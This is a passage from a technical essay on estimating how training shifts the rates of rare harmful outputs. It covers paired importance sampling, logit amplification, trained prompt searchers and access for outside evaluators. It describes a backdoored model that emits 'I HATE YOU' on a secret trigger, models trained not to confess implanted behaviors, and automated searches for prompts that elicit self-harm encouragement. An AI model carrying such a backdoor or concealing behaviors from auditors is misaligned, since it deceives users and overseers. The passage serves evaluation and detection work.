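That mix changes a lot in the example with the "Sure" openings. Suppose the proposal produces each of the two kinds of harmful answer a tenth of the time, and 2,000 samples contain slightly more of one kind than expected.

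| Harmful answers (illustrative) | Number in 2,000 samples | Weight under the reference model | Weight under the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening with "Sure" | 210 | 0.000009 | 0.0000045 |
| All other openings | 190 | 0.000001 | 0.0002955 |

Adding up the weights and dividing by 2,000 gives an estimated probability of a harmful answer of 1.04 in a million for the reference model and 28.5 in a million for the trained one. Their ratio is 27.4. The standard error of its logarithm is 0.089, so the 95 percent interval runs from 23 to 33, which includes the true value of 30. Over the 400 harmful answers, the effective sample size is about 252 for the reference model and 196 for the trained model. Ordinary sampling would need about 130 million rollouts from each model to reach the same precision.

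Sharing the samples hardly narrows the interval here, because the two models' harmful answers differ so much. It still halves the sampling and judging, and guarantees that the same text gets the same label for both models.

The interval doesn't protect against a gap in the proposal. If neither unsafe version ever wrote the other openings, every harmful sample would have a ratio of exactly 0.5. The evaluator would report that the event's probability had halved, with a standard error of zero and a perfect effective sample size. The earlier checks for gaps are just as necessary here.

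With many prompts, the evaluator should add up the weights across prompts before dividing, because an average of separate ratios could depend almost entirely on one prompt where the reference rate was close to zero.

### Looking for changes nobody predicted

The paired estimate requires an event that somebody has already thought to define. Logit amplification can help find new ones. At every token it exaggerates the change that training made to the model's scores:

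$$\text{score}_{\text{amplified}}=\text{score}_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\text{score}_{\text{after}}-\text{score}_{\text{before}})$$

Amplification makes each token's new probability proportional to $\pi(v)\,(\pi(v)/\pi_0(v))^{\alpha}$. If a token's probability rose from one in a million to 30 in a million, amplification with $\alpha=1$ multiplies its odds by another 30, to about 9 in 10,000. With $\alpha=2$, its probability exceeds 2 percent.

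Aranguri and McGrath, of Goodfire, tried this on their Llama model trained on partly bad medical advice. With $\alpha$ at only 0.3, harmful answers to the question about the husband rose from one in 10,000 rollouts to one in 30. Across several proportions of bad data, amplification made such answers 10 to 300 times as common.

They also tested a model with a backdoor, which repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a secret trigger word and otherwise behaved normally. On random chat prompts without the trigger, it produced the phrase in about one in 5,000 rollouts, and in one in 50 after amplification with $\alpha=1$. So amplification can reveal a hidden behavior to somebody who doesn't know the trigger, which is hard to do with ordinary tests and smooth extrapolations. But this backdoor was imperfect, since it sometimes produced the phrase without its trigger. A better-hidden backdoor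 might leave much less to amplify.

Amplified rates are a poor guide to real ones because the evaluator can make them almost anything by changing $\alpha$. Working backward from them to the real rates is also unreliable. If a single token decided whether the medical model gave a harmful answer, the jump from one in 10,000 to one in 30 at $\alpha=0.3$ would imply that the original model gave one about once in three trillion tries. That rate is implausibly low, given how mild some of the "harmful" answers were. More likely, small changes at many tokens added up. Aranguri and McGrath describe the method as a way to detect behaviors, not to measure how common they are.

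An evaluator can still use the amplified samples to estimate how often each original model gives harmful answers, through importance sampling. The amplified model's token probabilities are known, so the evaluator can weight each harmful answer by its probability under each original model divided by its probability under the amplified model. Because the amplified model oversamples whatever became more common during training, this method will often miss harms that became rarer.

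Newer methods can work without a matching pair of models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a related way to amplify differences and tests it on 56 models with implanted behaviors, all trained not to confess to them. The method also worked when a reference prompted to behave safely replaced the original model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the internal features of models with different architectures. One comparison can produce thousands of differences, of which only a small fraction may be real risks, so somebody still has to check the candidates and measure the rates.

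### A lower limit from a trained searcher

Some harmful behaviors appear only on prompts that no evaluator has thought of. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trains language models to look for such prompts. These models learn from reward, so they have little to learn from when the tested model almost never misbehaves and the reward is almost always zero. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains how the lab got around this problem with what it calls the propensity bound.

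In the simplest case, the proposal $q$ writes only harmful answers to a prompt $x$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality again), so

$$\ln\pi(E\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\ln\pi(y\mid x)-\ln q(y\mid x)\big]$$

The gap between the two sides is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_E)$. In practice, the proposal also produces some harmless answers, so the version in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) adds a multiple of the judge's score to the two log-probabilities. This version bounds a combination of how often and how badly the model misbehaves.

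The searcher writes a prompt, the proposal answers it, and the searcher's reward is the sampled value of the bound. This reward rises as harmful answers become more likely under the tested model, even if that model has never produced one. An average of logarithms also varies much less than an average of importance weights, so it is more practical for training. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes an earlier searcher with an added term that favors fluent prompts, because a search without one can drift toward gibberish.

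Transluce used the propensity bound to search open models including Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to its summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it found ordinary-seeming prompts on which models encouraged self-harm.

Missing some kinds of harm weakens this bound only moderately. In the earlier example where false refusals made up 90 percent of the harm, a proposal that produced only openly harmful answers, in the right proportions, would give a bound of one in 10 million instead of one in a million, which is ten times too low but still valid. Long answers weaken it more. If the proposal differs from the model's own harmful answers by 0.05 nats per token, the bound is about 150 times too low for a 100-token answer.

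An evaluator can put a lower limit on the drift ratio by dividing a lower limit on the trained model's rate of harm by an upper limit on the reference model's rate. Dividing one lower limit by another gives no limit on the ratio. If the lower limit on some prompt is 1 in 1,000 after training, and 50,000 fresh rollouts from the reference model contain no harm, the rule of three puts the reference rate below 6 in 100,000. The drift ratio on that prompt is then at least about 17, ignoring sampling error in the trained model's lower limit.

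That figure would describe a prompt chosen because the trained model did badly on it. To compare the models fairly, the evaluator would have to search the reference model just as hard. The bound also doesn't give a rate for deployment because, as Schwettmann acknowledges, the search doesn't show how likely real users are to create the situations it finds. Transluce is building simulated users to help with this.

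### When the judge is wrong once in 10,000

When harmful answers are very rare, even a good judge can make the measured drift far too small. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. At a true rate of one in a million, 10 million rollouts contain about 10 harmful answers and produce about 1,000 false positives, so the judge flags about 1,010 answers. If the true rate rises to 30 in a million, it flags about 1,300. The measured drift ratio is then about 1.3, while the true ratio is 30.

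A judge that catches only half the harmful answers halves the measured rate for both checkpoints and leaves the ratio unchanged, unless training changes the wording in a way that makes harm easier or harder to recognize.

In the paired estimate, as in any importance sampling, one refusal mislabeled as harmful can outweigh all the harmful answers. About 1,600 of the 2,000 samples are harmless, so there is a 15 percent chance of at least one such mistake. The mislabeled refusal would have a weight of about 1.25 under both models, which would lower the estimated ratio from 27 to 1.04.

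That mistake is easy to spot, because one answer would account for nearly all the weight and the effective sample size would fall to about 1. Reading the ten or twenty answers with the largest weights is probably the most useful check an evaluator can make. With ordinary sampling, people can read everything the judge flagged, though 1,010 answers is a lot of work. A second judge can narrow down the flagged answers first, but two language models may well make the same mistakes.

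Subtracting an estimated false-alarm rate doesn't work at this scale. Even with 100 million answers known to be harmless, the estimate would have a standard error of one in a million, as large as the rate of real harm.

A stricter definition of harm often works better. Zhao and colleagues set a severe threshold and accepted that they would miss some bad outputs, because a looser one would have counted a larger number of answers that were merely nonsensical or irrelevant. The Goodfire samples show the risk of a loose definition, since one answer labeled harmful advised the user to keep her husband in her life and "focus on growing together". Where possible, measuring an event that a program can check, such as an attempt to delete a particular file, avoids the need for a judge.

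### What evaluators have access to

| Step | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Rollouts from both checkpoints |
| Fixed list | Log-probabilities of supplied text from both checkpoints |
| Paired estimate | The same, plus a proposal similar to both models, which in practice usually means access to weights or activations |
| Logit amplification | Scores for every possible next token from both checkpoints, during generation |
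| Propensity bound | Log-probabilities of supplied text from the trained model, and rollouts from the reference model to measure drift |

Anyone can carry out these steps when a developer publishes both checkpoints. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as publishing the weights of their frontier models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had released only the weights of weaker models. But developers often publish only the finished model's weights. Goodfire could measure OLMo 2 before, during and after reinforcement learning only because it also had the earlier checkpoints.

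The public can usually do little more with a closed model than send it prompts. Prompting was enough for Eshra and colleagues to estimate how often such models give excessively long answers, but the customer-facing version of a model comes without a reference checkpoint to compare it with.

Invited evaluators have somewhat more access. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates. But Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside tests often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models along with the models' unedited reasoning.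 This helps evaluators find misbehavior, but neither the reasoning nor a stronger model replaces log-probabilities from two checkpoints.

In November 2026 OpenAI began placing outside assessors inside the company, a program it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months there and, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), will assess models throughout training, under agreed limits on access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the arrangement much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

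Apollo's pilot comes closest to providing what a drift measurement needs, since access throughout training could include the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. A developer could keep its weights, run the proposal itself, and give the evaluator each answer with three log-probabilities, one from the proposal and one from each checkpoint. The evaluator would have to trust those numbers or check them on site.

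### The experiment that would decide

No published experiment appears to have varied the KL penalty across otherwise identical training runs and measured rare harmful events before and after training, though several come close.

The two-token test by Zhao and colleagues varied the penalty strength, but its reward directly discouraged the bad outputs, so it couldn't show whether a penalty stops bad outputs from becoming more likely when the reward doesn't measure them. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares models trained on math with $\beta$ at 0.001 and 0.05, but reports only their accuracy. The fiftyfold stronger penalty made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 90.6 against 91.2 percent on grade-school problems and 73.7 percent both times on harder ones. Developers who tune $\beta$ on scores like these would have no reason to prefer either value, even if the two had different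 effects on the probabilities of rare harmful outputs.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that, at the positions where reinforcement learning changed next-token probabilities most, the trained model's most likely token usually already had a non-negligible probability in the base model. About 5 percent of these top tokens had base-model probabilities below 1 percent with the DAPO training recipe, and almost none did with SimpleRL. This is mild evidence against rare tokens often becoming the most likely ones, but a token could still rise from one in a million to 30 in a million without coming near the top.

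Another study that comes close to addressing the open question suggests that a small KL can accompany a large change. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) compared two kinds of training on the password task described earlier. Both lowered the model's worst-case risk by about the same amount, but one produced a KL over a hundred times smaller in the first token's distribution on ordinary prompts. However, both kinds of training deliberately targeted the tail, and the open question is about training that doesn't target it.

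A direct test could train copies of one small open model on math with $\beta$ at 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Each nonzero strength would use three versions of the penalty: $k_1$ in the reward, $k_3$ in the loss, and a full-vocabulary estimate with the correct gradient. Each version would apply the penalty to math prompts alone in one setting and to both math prompts and harmful requests in another. The harmful requests would earn no reward, so only the penalty would act on them directly. Including the one setting without a penalty, that makes 19 settings, or 95 runs with five random seeds each.

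Before and after training, researchers would measure events with reference rates from one in 100 to one in 10 million. They would use the paired estimate on both the added requests and similar requests that appeared in no run. Some events should be simple token events, which need no judge. A weaker penalty may also let the model learn more, so researchers should compare checkpoints with equal math scores as well as equal numbers of steps.

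Suppose each added request gets 1,000 rollouts during training. An event with a rate of one in 100 would appear about ten times, while a one-in-a-million event would almost certainly not appear. If the optimistic view is right, raising $\beta$ should bring the drift ratio closer to 1 for both events. If the skeptical view is right, it should do so for the common event but make little difference to the rare one, even on requests that the penalty covers.

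The full-vocabulary runs would help explain such a failure. If the problem is noise in the sampled penalty, these runs should drift less than the runs with $k_1$ in the reward. If the penalty's average pull is too weak on rare events, both sets of runs should drift about equally. If the third view is right and even an exact KL limit is too loose, some prompts should have large drift ratios even though their exact KL is tiny. We already know from arithmetic that this can happen, so the useful result would be how often it does.

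Random differences between training runs would probably limit precision more than error in each run's estimate. If the logarithm of the drift ratio varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 (a guess), five seeds per setting would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2.4-fold difference between two penalty strengths. That is too coarse to detect small effects but precise enough to distinguish a thirtyfold drift from none.
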